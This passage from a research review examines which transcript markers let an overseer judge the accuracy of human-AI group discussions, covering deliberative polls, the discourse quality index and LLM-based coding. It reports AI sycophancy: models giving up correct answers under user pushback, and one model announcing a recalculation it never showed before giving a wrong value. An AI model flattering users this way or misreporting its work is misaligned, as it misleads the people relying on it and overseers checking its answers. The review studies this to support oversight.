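| OLMo-2-7B, 1,024 tokens | 19.7% | 33.7% | +2.2 |

With long replies, both Qwen models gained significantly from the challenge, while OLMo-2-7B's gain could be due to chance. Lee shows that a challenge raises accuracy only if the model was initially right less than c/(c + k) of the time, where c is the share of its wrong answers that it corrects and k is the share of its right answers that it abandons. For Qwen3-4B with long replies, this threshold is 76%, and the model started at 66%. For the two models that abandoned over 40% of their right answers, the threshold is only about 25%, so a challenge would make almost any useful model with similar rates less accurate.

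Lee's figures also give a rough estimate of how far an overseer can trust a changed answer. Out of 1,000 questions, Qwen3-4B with long replies moved from wrong to right about 147 times and from right to wrong about 90 times. A changed answer was therefore right at most 62% of the time (less if the model sometimes moved from one wrong answer to another). An answer it kept was right at least 75% of the time. Challenging the model improved its answers overall, but the answers it kept were still more reliable than the ones it changed.

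Apologies did not reliably show whether a model had changed its answer. OLMo-2-7B opened 80% of its longer replies with a concession such as "You're right", but it abandoned only about a fifth of its right answers. Disagreement can be equally hard to spot. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that models correcting a user's false claim often obscured the correction with affirmative or indirect phrasing in all five languages tested. An overseer should therefore compare a member's answers before and after the challenge instead of relying on phrases that sound like agreement.

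### Whether the reply shows new work

Checking whether the model worked through the problem again may be a better way to tell correction from giving way. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested this on arithmetic problems with six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They compared replies in the same conversation with and without the user's disagreement, to subtract changes that would have happened anyway.

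Two Anthropic models reacted in opposite ways when the user stated a contrary opinion fairly confidently. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 percentage points, while Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more often, by about 17 points. Sonnet 4.6 mostly changed its answers after recalculating. Without pressure, 15% of its replies contained visible calculations, but 70% to 91% did under four of the six civil forms of pressure. Between 85% and 94% of those replies ended with the right answer.

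Haiku 4.5 usually gave in to the user without doing any new work. When the user stated the contrary opinion, 98% of its replies without visible calculations changed the answer. In one conversation, it announced a recalculation but showed none, and gave a new, wrong value. An overseer would therefore need to check that a reply contains the calculation it announces.

A written derivation can also make an error harder to correct. Huang and Zhang replaced Sonnet 4.6's answer with a derivation that contained one mistake. When the user disputed it, the model was 29 to 41 percentage points less likely to abandon the wrong answer than when the answer gave only the wrong value, though this effect depended on the model and the kind of pressure. Reasons supplied by the user can also mislead a model. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), wrong suggestions lowered performance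 by 34% on average when they came with a justification written by another model, compared with 11% and 7% when they were presented in the two other ways.

All these tests involve one model and a scripted user. In a real group, the person who challenges the AI may have a good reason, and other members may defend its original answer. The tests show that an AI's change of mind is weak evidence by itself, but they don't measure how often it misleads a group.

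### Admitted error as a predictor

Conversation researchers study admitting errors as part of "repair", the ways speakers fix mistakes and misunderstandings. They distinguish repair from "grounding", which means checking that both sides understand the same thing. In *Predicting Teamwork Performance Using a Large Language Model*, Kartigueyan and Salisbury tested whether such talk predicts success in the video game *Keep Talking and Nobody Explodes*. One player sees a bomb and the other has the manual for defusing it, so they can succeed only by describing things to each other accurately.

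Kartigueyan and Salisbury used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to label the repair and grounding statements in 63 attempts from ten YouTube videos. Thirty of the attempts succeeded. Players corrected themselves more often in failed attempts (p = 0.02) and repeated what their partner had said more often in successful ones (p = 0.01). After correction for multiple comparisons, both p-values rose to 0.06, which met the study's lenient threshold of 0.1.

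A model based on three kinds of statement and the puzzle's difficulty correctly predicted 14 of the attempts held back for testing (88%), but there were only 16. In repeated tests on different parts of the data, its accuracy averaged about 73%, compared with 52% for always predicting failure. Even 73% may be too high, because Kartigueyan and Salisbury selected the three kinds of statement using the full dataset and the same players appear in many attempts. Two videos featured retired US Army bomb technicians, who repeated each other's statements much more than the amateurs did and succeeded in five of their six attempts. Repetition may therefore partly reflect training and skill.

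The number of corrections depends partly on how many errors a group makes, so the result for self-correction doesn't mean that admitting errors is harmful. A group that makes ten errors and corrects eight produces four times as many corrections as a group that makes two and corrects both, but it still has two errors left. The share of errors corrected would be more useful to an overseer, but a transcript contains no label for the errors that nobody noticed.

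An overseer could at least trace the corrections using the method in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recorded every message between a scientist and a team of AI agents during three series of X-ray experiments. Language models then searched the transcripts for each correction and linked it to the original mistake, the message pointing it out and the message reporting the fix. A link counted only if two of three separate checks confirmed it. Between 59% and 68% of the corrections involved more than one participant, so counting only members' admissions of their own errors would have missed much of the process.

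Luthra and colleagues describe who corrected whom, but don't test whether more corrections led to better results. No published study appears to isolate admitted error as a predictor of correct answers in human-AI groups. A good test would compare groups that made similar errors, record whether anyone admitted them, and check whether the final answer was right. If the groups' errors weren't similar, the test would mostly measure how many mistakes each group made.

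## Reasons, respect and the measures used in deliberative polling

A group member's change of mind is easier to trust when they give a good reason for it. For more than twenty years, political scientists have scored the reasons people give in debates and the respect they show each other. An overseer could score a group's transcript in the same way. But researchers developed these measures for policy questions, most of which have no correct answer, so they have mainly compared the scores with changes of opinion, not with accuracy.

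### How a deliberative poll works

Much of this research uses deliberative polls, a format that the political scientist James Fishkin developed to find out what a population would think about an issue if people had time to learn about it and discuss it. A typical poll has six steps:

1. A polling firm recruits a random sample of the population.
2. The participants answer a survey before they see any material.
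3. They read a briefing that sets out arguments for and against each proposal.
4. The organisers assign them at random to small groups, which discuss the proposals with a moderator.
5. The groups draw up questions for a panel of experts, who answer them in front of everyone.
6. The participants answer the survey again.

The organisers usually don't ask participants for a vote or joint statement, to protect them from social pressure. An overseer would therefore find no group answer to check. The result of a poll is the difference between the surveys taken before and after deliberation.

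Part of that difference may be a gain in knowledge. Participants in EuroPolis, a 2009 poll in Brussels on immigration and climate change, answered three factual questions about immigration, such as what a "Blue card" worker is. But most survey questions are about opinions. Someone who moves from 3 to 7 on a ten-point scale about admitting more refugees has not become more or less correct. In principle, we could compare their new opinion with the one they would hold after unlimited information and thought, but nobody can observe the latter.

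Researchers can at least describe how opinions moved. Suppose three people start at 2, 5 and 8 on a scale, and after deliberation the three positions are 4, 5 and 6. The person at 2 may have moved to 4 and the person at 8 to 6, which keeps the group's order, or they may have moved to 6 and 4, which reverses it. The average and the spread are the same either way. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two cases with Kendall's rank correlation between the first and second surveys, which is 1 in the first case and −1 in the second.

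One analysis covered two polls that Stanford researchers ran with the technology company Meta, one on the metaverse and one on generative AI. When people were ranked by their opinions, the order changed more among participants than in a control group on 97% of the questions in the first poll and 93% in the second. Taking part therefore did more than push everybody in the same direction. But the small-group discussions may not have caused the reordering, because participants had also read briefings and listened to experts. The reordering also doesn't necessarily mean that participants' opinions improved.

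An automated moderator ran the small groups in these polls. It kept a queue of speakers, gave each of them up to 45 seconds and let the group vote to move on to the next topic. This is the simplest form of process facilitation, so the results provide little evidence about AI that prompts members or suggests arguments.

### The discourse quality index

The best-known way to score such discussions is the discourse quality index, which Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues (2003), in *Measuring Political Deliberation*, developed for parliamentary debates. They took its standards from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it after free and reasoned discussion. Coders divide a debate into speeches and score those that contain a demand, meaning a proposal about what to decide. There are seven categories:

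| Category | Lowest code | Highest code |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | 0: an interruption disturbs the speaker | 1: the speaker can take part normally |
| Level of justification | 0: no reason | 3: two or more complete reasons |
| Content of justification | 0: the interests of particular groups | 2: the common good |
| Respect for groups | 0: only negative remarks about the people a policy would help | 2: at least one positive remark |
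| Respect for demands | 0: only negative remarks about others' proposals | 2: at least one positive remark |
| Respect for counterarguments | 0: the speaker ignores them | 3: the speaker acknowledges their value |
| Constructive politics | 0: no attempt at compromise | 2: a compromise on the issue under debate |

The level of justification depends on how completely a speaker connects a demand to a reason. A speech scores 1 if it gives a reason without showing how the reason supports the demand, and 2 if it completely connects one reason to the demand.

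Suppose a town council is debating whether to close Mill Street to cars, and one member has asked to keep it open for the sake of the shops. Another replies:

"The shop owners are afraid of losing customers, and that's a fair point. But we should close the street. Without cars there would be less exhaust, so the children at the school would breathe cleaner air. Drivers could no longer turn across the crossing, so fewer people would get hurt. The whole town would benefit, and we could still let delivery vans in until ten."

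Nobody interrupts, so participation is 1. The speech scores 3 for level of justification because it connects the closure to both cleaner air and fewer injuries. For content, it scores 0 and 2 because it mentions particular groups as well as the whole town, and coders may record both. Respect for groups is 1 because the speaker says nothing positive or negative about the children. Respect for demands is also 1 because the speaker opposes keeping the street open without praising or attacking the proposal. "That's a fair point" scores 3 for respect for counterarguments, and the exception for delivery vans gets 2 for constructive politics.

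None of these scores depends on whether the speaker is right. The speech would still get 3 for justification even if closing Mill Street sent all its traffic past the school's other entrance and the children breathed dirtier air. The index also leaves out sincerity, although Habermas considered it essential, because coders cannot observe what speakers really want.

Two of the index's creators tested it on a 1998 House of Commons debate about women's issues. They independently coded 56 speeches and agreed on 461 of 504 judgements (91.5%). That figure is somewhat inflated, because three of the nine judgements were the same for every speech. No speaker complained of an interruption, all mentioned group interests, and none offered a compromise. Without those three judgements, agreement falls to 87%. Agreement was lowest, at 73% (a kappa of 0.62), for level of justification, the category closest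 to measuring the quality of the reasoning.

Coders who did not help design the scheme may find it harder to use. The three who coded EuroPolis at first reached only satisfactory agreement on the level and content of justification. Agreement was very good after the research team clarified the disagreements and recoded the speeches.

Combining the categories into one number is also difficult. In the nine Commons speeches that coders could score on five categories, speakers who showed more respect for other people's demands tended to score lower on the other four. Steenbergen and colleagues therefore built their main index from only three parts: level of justification, respect for groups, and whether the speaker appealed to the common good. The Mill Street speech would score 5 out of 6. Bächtiger and Lindell point out that research has not established thresholds for high and low quality, so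 an overseer could not look up whether that score is good enough.

### What the scores predict

The most detailed test of the index on ordinary citizens comes from EuroPolis, a deliberative poll of 348 people from across the European Union. In *Deliberative Abilities and Influence in a Transnational Deliberative Poll (EuroPolis)*, Gerber, Bächtiger and colleagues (2016) coded 944 speeches about immigration from 13 of the poll's 25 groups. They used an updated index that also recorded questions and personal stories, and noted whether each person reached a high standard in each category at least once.

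About 10% of participants met all six standards. Sophisticated justification was the hardest, and an average participant had a 37% chance of meeting it. People who met one standard were more likely to meet the others, so the index seems to measure a general skill in individuals. But when Gerber and colleagues compared whole groups, as an overseer would usually want to do, the categories did not go together in the same way.

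Sophisticated justifications were not evenly spread among participants, and working-class participants from Central and Eastern Europe produced none. Gerber and her co-authors relied on translations for many speeches, but controlling for translation did not change the results. A high score may therefore partly reflect education, experience or a way of speaking. An overseer who gave more weight to members who argue in this style might give less to a member who knew the right answer but put it plainly.

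Gerber and colleagues then tested whether the level of justification in a group predicted how its members' opinions changed. In groups with better-justified speeches, views on immigration moved further between the two surveys (p < 0.05), but the level of justification did not predict the direction of the change. The result for the size of the change is fragile because it is based on 13 groups and the estimate is only about twice its standard error. An earlier analysis of EuroPolis by David Sanders had found no significant link between participants' own ratings of the discussion and opinion change. Coded transcripts may therefore contain information that such ratings don't capture.

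Neither result concerns accuracy. Gerber's team included knowledge gains among the possible causes of opinion change, but did not test whether people learned more from better-justified discussions.

Goyal and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger set of transcripts. They studied a 2021 poll of 617 people from American colleges and universities, who discussed political reform, climate policy and the economy in 116 groups. A language model coded 6,232 statements for whether they supported the proposal, how well they justified their position and whether they added anything new. The more support members expressed for a proposal, the more their group's opinion tended to move in its favour. Members who said nothing on the topic tended to move the same way, but the relation was weaker for them.

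This relation was stronger in groups that justified their positions better, but new information did not strengthen it. This does not necessarily contradict the hidden-profile experiments, where the right answer depended on private facts, because everyone in the poll had read the same briefing. The poll also measured whether people were persuaded, and good justification could make a mistaken proposal more persuasive too.

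In *How Much Disagreement is Good for Democratic Deliberation*, Esterling, Fung and Lee studied an event where more than 2,000 Californians discussed health care reform in groups of about ten. People were most satisfied in groups with moderate ideological differences, and less satisfied in groups that were very similar or very divided. This supports mixing people with different views, but the researchers measured disagreement with a survey before the event, not from transcripts. Participants can also be satisfied with a discussion that led them to a wrong conclusion.

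Surveys from 21 deliberative polls, covering 372 small groups, show little sign that discussion distorts opinion by pushing members towards conformity, extremes, or the views of richer and better-educated members, all of which are common worries. Opinions within a group became more alike on 59.5% of the issues it discussed, but the average change was tiny. Shifts towards extremes and towards the initial views of more advantaged members each occurred slightly less than half the time. These results give an overseer some reassurance about moderated discussions with balanced briefings, but they do not show that people's new opinions were better informed.

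A discussion can therefore deserve a high score even if its conclusion is no more trustworthy. People may reasonably value a discussion in which members explain themselves and take objections seriously, whatever it concludes, and those affected by a decision may find it easier to accept. Some theorists also claim that democracy has "epistemic value", which *The Epistemic Value of Democratic Deliberation* (2018) describes as a tendency to make good or correct decisions. Testing that claim requires questions with checkable answers, and the studies that coded deliberative polls did not use correct answers to such questions as their outcome.

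### Language models as coders

Coding speeches by hand is slow, which is one reason Gerber's team analysed only about half of the EuroPolis groups. Language models can now score every message. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) used one to score 391 online discussions, each among three Americans. The topics were work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), live facial recognition by the police, and federal funding for public broadcasters.

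Before the discussion, some participants spent seven minutes talking to an AI that asked about their reasons, their assumptions and how an opponent might think. Others answered similar questions in writing or watched an unrelated video. The AI did not join the group discussions, so these were not human-AI groups. Gemma 4, an open model from Google, scored each relevant message on a version of the discourse quality index. This version replaced participation with engagement, meaning whether the writer responded to what others had said.

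Groups whose members had talked to the AI scored higher, with 61.8% of them above the median of the groups that had watched the video. The improvement was concentrated in groups with both supporters and opponents of the policy. Writing without the AI did not detectably change the scores.

Better scores did not bring larger changes of opinion, as the EuroPolis result might have led us to expect. Between the first and last surveys, participants moved an average of 0.73 points on a seven-point scale if they had talked to the AI, 0.76 if they had written down their thoughts and 0.79 if they had watched the video. Those who talked to the AI made more of their changes before the group discussion. Li and colleagues asked participants how well they understood the policy but did not report a factual test, so we can't tell whether the better-scoring groups knew more.

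To check the automated scores, they ran Gemma three times, had a second Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, score the same messages, and asked three crowd workers to rate each of 108 messages. The table shows how strongly Gemma's scores for individual messages correlated with each of the other sets of scores.

| Category | Gemma on another run | Gemini | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
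| Level of justification | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Content of justification | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Respect for groups | 0.76 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| Respect for demands | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Respect for counterarguments | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Constructive politics | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Total score | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.70 |

In every category, Gemma's ratings matched its own repeat ratings most closely and human ratings least closely. An overseer who tested an automated coder only by rerunning it would therefore overestimate how well it matched human judgement. Gemma's total score correlated fairly well with the human ratings, but the two were identical for only 15% of messages and within one point for 48%. Agreement with people was highest for level of justification, which is encouraging because that is also the category that polls have linked to opinion change.

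Respect for groups did worst, with a correlation close to 0, partly because most messages contain nothing explicitly positive or negative about any group and get the same middle code. Gemma and the human raters gave identical codes to 73% of messages in this category, but they did not pick out the same exceptions. The human raters are also an imperfect standard, since all three agreed on whether a message was relevant to the policy in only 84% of cases.

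Another reason for caution about the improvement is that Gemma 4 both talked to participants and scored their discussions, so it may have scored ways of arguing more highly if it had encouraged them. Gemini's scores for whole groups correlated at 0.88 with Gemma's, which reduces this concern but does not rule out bias. Human coders who did not know which groups had talked to the AI could settle whether the scores were biased.

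### Reasons when the answer can be checked

Experiments with puzzles provide stronger evidence that reasons help groups reach correct answers. *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014) reports four experiments on problems with demonstrable answers. In two of them, people answered alone and then read an argument against their answer, with no indication of its author's confidence. Many people with a wrong answer switched to the right one, and hardly anyone switched to a wrong one. The least confident people were no more likely to change their minds than the most confident.

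In the other two experiments, one with adults and one with ten-year-olds, participants solved problems alone, then in groups, then solved new problems alone. A member who had the right answer nearly always convinced the group, even when someone else was more confident. Many participants then solved the new problems, so they had understood the argument rather than just going along with it.

In StreetCrowd, by contrast, teams tended to favour the more confident of two equally accurate players, probably because a guess about a photograph is hard to prove. Reasons should therefore be a better sign of a correct answer on questions whose answers are easier to prove, provided that somebody in the group has found the answer.

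An overseer can't rely on the discourse quality index to recognise those reasons. In the Wason task, one member might say "turn the 4, because a consonant behind it would break the rule", and another "turn the 7, because a vowel behind it would break the rule". Both would score 2 for justification, because each makes one complete link between a demand and a reason, but only the second is right. An overseer who can't follow the argument could give each member a similar problem to solve alone, as in the last step of Trouche's experiments. Members who solve it have probably understood the reasoning, but this test requires more than a transcript.

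Tschan, Semmer and colleagues (2009), in *Explicit Reasoning, Confirmation Bias, and Illusory Transactive Memory*, asked 20 groups of physicians to diagnose a simulated emergency patient, some of whose symptoms pointed to a wrong diagnosis. Six groups found the right diagnosis without help, eight found it with help and six missed it. Groups did better when members reasoned explicitly and when they "talked to the room", addressing everybody instead of one colleague. The amount of information they considered did not reliably predict success.

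This study of physicians comes closer to what an overseer needs than the opinion polls do, because the patient's illness was known and the markers came from what the physicians said. It also suggests why information alone may not be enough. When some of the facts fit a tempting wrong answer, a group has to work out which explanation fits all of them, and reasoning aloud lets colleagues notice gaps. But 20 groups is a small sample, and more skilled physicians may reason aloud more and also make better diagnoses.

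Some physicians also listened to the patient's lungs and heard a difference between the two sides, as the wrong diagnosis implied, although the sounds were identical. Their report would appear in a transcript as new evidence. Others read the patient's chart but did not mention the crucial information in it, so their colleagues got the impression that it contained nothing important. An overseer who doesn't know the diagnosis can still look for this second pattern by checking whether each person who consulted a document told the group what it said.

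## How the markers change meaning when a member is an AI

Reasoning aloud in an emergency takes physicians time and attention, and they often hesitate when they are unsure. An AI can produce equally careful-sounding sentences with almost no effort, whether or not it has the right diagnosis. Researchers developed most transcript markers by studying groups of people, so an overseer needs to know which ones still predict correct judgments when a member is an AI.

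### Why a marker may not carry over

Writing a message takes a person some effort, so people who write a lot usually have a reason to. An AI can write without effort, and its developers decide how often it does. Yan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, put 905 people into 572 groups of three, many of which included one or two AIs. Their software checked the chat about every 25 seconds and gave each AI a 50% chance of posting, or about 12 messages in a ten-minute discussion. Nixon, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Out of sync*, used a platform that kept the AI to about 30% of the turns. In both studies, the AI's share of the conversation mostly reflects a setting rather than how much it had to contribute.

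People also tend to write differently when they are unsure. Less confident players in StreetCrowd asked more questions. But a language model can write as smoothly when it is wrong as when it is right. In one conversation that Sheffer and colleagues published, a student dropped a correct answer in favor of an AI's confident but wrong one.

Developers can also set an AI's tone. Yan and colleagues instructed some AIs to encourage others and build agreement, and some to question and challenge. Both kinds wrote messages of similar length, but the supportive AIs used more positive language, by more than one standard deviation. A person's praise or criticism of an idea is usually a reaction to the idea, whereas these AIs' praise and criticism depended heavily on their assigned role.

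Leaving out the AI's messages would not solve the whole problem, because people change how they talk in response to an AI. Nixon and colleagues had 17 student teams work with the same AI over several weeks. In some teams it challenged quick agreement, and in others it played a supportive role, drawing in quieter members. From the first session, students used more social language towards the supportive AI than towards the challenging one. Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024), in *AI's Social Forcefield*, also found that exposure to AI-generated language changed how people on a team spoke.

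These effects can change over time. Teams with the supportive AI at first rated their collaboration lower than the other teams did, but rated it higher by the end. Nixon and colleagues also revised the AI's instructions after the first session. An overseer who has found a useful cut-off for a marker would need to retest it after such a revision.

### Conversations that GPT-4 wrote by itself

A comparison of real and simulated arguments shows how a marker can stop predicting outcomes. D'Costa, Rowbotham and Hu (2024), in *What you say or how you say it?*, took 12,630 discussions from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions, and had GPT-4 write 1,200 conversations containing a conflict. They trained programs to predict from features of the text whether each conflict ended destructively or constructively. On Reddit, "destructive" meant the discussion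 turned into personal attacks, and "constructive" meant someone changed their mind.

The best predictors on Reddit included how regularly people took turns, how equally they shared the talking, and when they posted. None of these predicted outcomes in the conversations GPT-4 simulated. GPT-4 usually made its speakers alternate, so turn-taking and balance hardly varied and couldn't distinguish one outcome from another. If every conversation has a turn balance of 1.0, for example, balance has an AUC of 0.5, which is no better than chance. Timing didn't help either, because the simulated messages had arbitrary time stamps.

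The programs were nevertheless more accurate on the simulated conversations. They reached an F1 score of 0.98 on these and 0.88 on Reddit, using only features of how the speakers expressed themselves. (F1 is 1 when a program finds every case without false alarms.) This is probably because D'Costa and colleagues had told GPT-4 which kind of ending to write, so the speakers' emotions and politeness revealed the ending. An overseer who tuned markers on simulated discussions might therefore rely too much on tone and overestimate the markers' accuracy.

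The outcome in both datasets was conflict, not correctness. People can change their minds for the worse, and a group can politely agree on a wrong answer without any destructive conflict. The simulated conversations had no human participants, so they can't show how people behave when an AI joins them.

In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o played the members of groups that discussed foreign-policy choices. In five of six comparisons, changing the scenario shifted the simulated groups' decisions in the same direction as the human groups'. But a simulation can match the direction of these shifts without realistic turn-taking, so the result doesn't show that markers would work the same way in simulated and human groups.

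### What an AI teammate adds to the discussion

Groups that include both people and an AI provide more direct evidence. In *Read the Room or Lead the Room*, Choi, Samadi and colleagues (2025) gave 179 students survival exercises, in which a team imagines it has crashed on the moon or in a cold wilderness and ranks 15 salvaged items by importance. Thirty-seven teams had three students, and another 37 had two students and a GPT-4-based AI.

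Choi and colleagues analysed the chats with two automated methods. One counts words in categories such as leadership and politeness. The other, group communication analysis, compares the meaning of each message with that of earlier ones. The table gives averages for each kind of member.

| Measure | AI | Students working with an AI | Students in all-human teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 23.0 | 17.2 | 21.5 |
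| Similarity to the member's own earlier messages | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| New information | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Information relative to length | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Language of leadership and status | 75.9 | 46.9 | 40.3 |

The AI sent about 40% of the messages in its teams, where an equal share would be 33%. Its messages were nearly three times as long as the students', although it had been told to keep them short. It often organised the work by proposing ways to sort the items, setting priorities and asking the others to agree.

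Choi and colleagues describe the AI as "socially detached", meaning it was very active but mostly continued its own points instead of building on what others said. When one student wrote "fire" to celebrate the finished list, the AI replied that fire can't burn on the moon.

Students who worked with the AI used more social language than those in all-human teams. Some treated it as a secretary, asking it to repeat the list or confirm a judgement, and many of their replies to its proposals were short and passive. An overseer should therefore be careful about counting "ok" after an AI's proposal as independent agreement.

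Choi and colleagues do not report how accurate the teams' rankings were, although the exercise has a fixed answer, so none of this shows that the AI made the answers worse. Repetition can also be useful. In the experiment by Córdova and colleagues, the AI facilitator often summarised facts that members had already shared, and groups with a facilitator made more correct choices.

*The Social Cost of an AI Teammate*, a 2026 experiment by some of the same researchers, found a similar pattern with a different model. According to Graffius (2026), in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"*, the researchers randomly assigned students to either 16 teams of two people and an AI or 17 teams of three people. The AI, which ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, talked the most and added the least new information. Students in the mixed teams responded less to one another and reported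 a weaker sense of belonging. They felt less valued the more the AI dominated the chat.

Graffius points out that the mixed teams had one fewer person, which could itself have changed how people responded to each other. The teams discussed a moral dilemma about a mountain rescue, and the experiment had no strong measure of decision quality. Like Choi's experiment, this one shows how an AI can change the values of markers, but not whether those values still predict correct answers.

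### Balance among all members or only among the people

When an AI talks this much, turn balance depends heavily on whether the overseer counts the AI's turns. Suppose two teams each have two people and an AI, and each discussion has 100 turns. The table shows each team's balance as normalised entropy, where 1 means equal shares.

| Team | AI's turns | First person's turns | Second person's turns | Balance over all members | Balance over people only |
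|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| B | 40 | 45 | 15 | 0.92 | 0.81 |

Team B looks more balanced than team A when the AI counts as a member, but less balanced when only the people are counted. Team A's lower score over all members comes entirely from the AI. Team B's higher score makes it easy to miss that one person took three times as many turns as the other.

Holding the AI's share of the turns constant creates another problem. If the AI in a three-member team always takes 30% of the turns, the balance over all members can't fall below 0.56, even if one of the two people never writes anything. An overseer who checked only discussions with a balance below 0.5 would never check such a discussion. The balance over the two people alone would be 0.

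An overseer should record the AI's share of the talk separately from the balance among the people, because people can speak equally often and still hardly discuss the question. If the AI took 90 turns and each person took five, for example, the balance among the people would be a perfect 1.0.

Counting words is safer than counting turns, because an AI can write long messages. In a team that matched the averages in Choi's experiment, the balance across all members would be 0.99 if measured by messages but about 0.80 if measured by words.

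Researchers have not shown that either number predicts correct answers in mixed groups. Córdova and colleagues measured how unequally the three people in each group shared the words, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all shares are equal. The coefficient averaged about 0.19 and was similar with and without an AI facilitator, although groups with the facilitator chose correctly more often.

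The six teams in *AI-Augmented Co-Design in Healthcare* are too few to settle the question. The AI also prompted quieter members when participation became uneven, so the balance in participation partly reflected its interventions.

### When a discussion looks worse but people learn more

The experiment by Yan and colleagues comes closer to comparing a marker with correct answers. One of its three tasks was a winter survival exercise with an expert ranking. People ranked the items alone, discussed them for ten minutes and ranked them alone again. The experimenters did not tell them that some members might be AIs.

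Two raters also scored the chats without knowing which groups included an AI. They judged how well members shared ideas, engaged with each other and worked towards a conclusion. An overseer could give such a score without knowing the right answer, so it counts as a marker.

Discussion scores were 0.59 standard deviations better in groups of two people and a supportive AI than in all-human groups, and 0.86 standard deviations worse when the AI was contrarian. But in the survival exercise, people in groups with one contrarian AI improved 0.85 standard deviations more than people in all-human groups. An overseer who trusted the discussion scores could therefore have favoured the less useful discussions.

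This reversal is only a possibility. The two discussion scores appear to come from the creative-writing task, so the survival discussions with a contrarian AI may not have looked worse. Yan and colleagues also measured how much each person improved, not whether the group reached a correct answer.

Disagreement may not explain the improvement either, because people who worked with two supportive AIs also improved more than people in all-human groups, by 0.62 standard deviations. Researchers have used versions of this exercise since the 1980s, so the AIs may have learned something close to the expert ranking in training and passed it on.

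A stronger test would measure the markers in each human-AI group and check whether they predict correct answers among groups with the same kind of AI. No published experiment appears to have done this for turn balance, objections or the quality of reasons.

### How to recompute the markers

Until researchers run such tests, an overseer can at least keep the people's contributions separate from the AI's. This requires a reliable record of which members are AIs, because a reader may not be able to tell from the chat. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026), the 786 participants did no better than chance at telling AI teammates from human ones.

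The adjustments in the table follow from the evidence on each marker, but nobody has validated them as a set. The last column gives the closest available test in human-AI groups.

| Marker | How to recompute it when an AI takes part | Has anyone tested it in human-AI groups? |
|---|---|---|
| Turn balance | Calculate it over the people's words, and record the AI's share separately | Not as a predictor within groups of the same kind. In the experiment by Córdova and colleagues, accuracy rose but balance did not change |
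| Amount and pace of talk | Count only the people's messages | Not directly. Schumann and colleagues found higher accuracy with an AI, but people wrote at the same rate |
| Private information | Record who first mentioned each fact, and compare the AI's messages with its logged documents | Partly. Better-informed groups chose correctly more often with Córdova and colleagues' facilitator, but measuring this required the answer key |
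| Different starting answers | Collect every member's answer before the discussion, and don't treat copies of one model as independent | No test of whether the number of different answers predicts success |
| Objections and questions | Count those from people separately, and check whether anyone answered the AI's | Only indirectly. People improved more with a contrarian AI in one task of Yan and colleagues' persona experiment |
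| Consensus | Have each person submit a final answer separately, and note whether the AI proposed it first | Not as a predictor. Shao's evidence on excess agreement comes from all-AI groups |
| Stated doubt | Ask people for confidence ratings before the discussion, and ask the AI the same question several times | Partly. In Sheffer and colleagues' student-AI pairs, the more accurate partner was usually wrong when its confidence was low |
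| Changes of mind and admitted error | Compare answers before and after, and look for a new reason or calculation instead of an apology | Only in published examples and in tests of one model with a scripted user |
| Reasons and respect | Score people and AIs separately, and give no credit for an AI's polite tone | No test against correct answers |

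## How well the markers predict together, and what a checker gains

None of these markers is reliable enough to use alone, and combining a few of them improves prediction only modestly. Suppose a marker's scores follow bell curves of equal width among right and wrong answers. If its AUC is 0.60, the averages of the two curves are only 0.36 standard deviations apart. Three such markers would together reach an AUC of about 0.67, and it would take about eleven to reach 0.80. These figures assume that the markers are independent of each other among right answers and among wrong ones. The real gain is probably smaller because the markers overlap, since a long discussion tends to contain more questions, objections and proposed answers.

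### What predicted a productive StreetCrowd game

The largest test of combined markers is the StreetCrowd study by Niculae and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil. They tested whether a program could identify the games in which the team did worse than its members' average (32% of 1,450 games) without knowing where the photographs were taken. The conversations were short, averaging 12 messages and 65 words.

To trace how ideas moved through a conversation, they counted a word as an idea once a second player repeated it. If one player writes "maybe Portugal?" and another replies that Portugal fits the road signs, "Portugal" is an idea, and the first player introduced it with a hedge. They also measured how evenly players contributed, using normalised entropy, and how many of each other's words players repeated. The other features were about wording, such as hedges, geographical terms and sequences of parts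 of speech.

The total number of hedging words was not predictive, and hedges mattered only when they appeared next to ideas. Teams that beat their best member were less likely to hedge when they introduced an idea (p < 0.0001), and hedging when players took up someone else's idea was also predictive. An overseer who counts every "maybe" in a transcript will therefore include many hedges that don't help predict the outcome.

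Teams that beat their best member also shared control of the map marker more evenly (p = 0.006), and the player who introduced the most ideas introduced fewer than their counterpart in other teams (p = 0.01). Players in these teams repeated less of each other's language. The number of ideas is harder to use as a marker, because both the best and the worst teams discussed fewer ideas than the rest. The best teams may have avoided distractions, while the worst may have failed to discuss the clues behind their own guesses. Rating teams higher for having more ideas, or for having fewer, would therefore misjudge one of these groups.

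Productive and unproductive teams both settled gradually on a final guess, but successive guesses moved towards the true location in productive games and away from it in unproductive ones. An overseer could not have told from the convergence alone whether a team was approaching the right answer.

Niculae and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil then trained logistic regression models, which estimate the chance of an outcome from a weighted sum of the features. The table gives the AUC for three outcomes, first using the whole conversation and then using only its first 20 seconds. The basic facts in the first row are team size, messages per player and conversation length.

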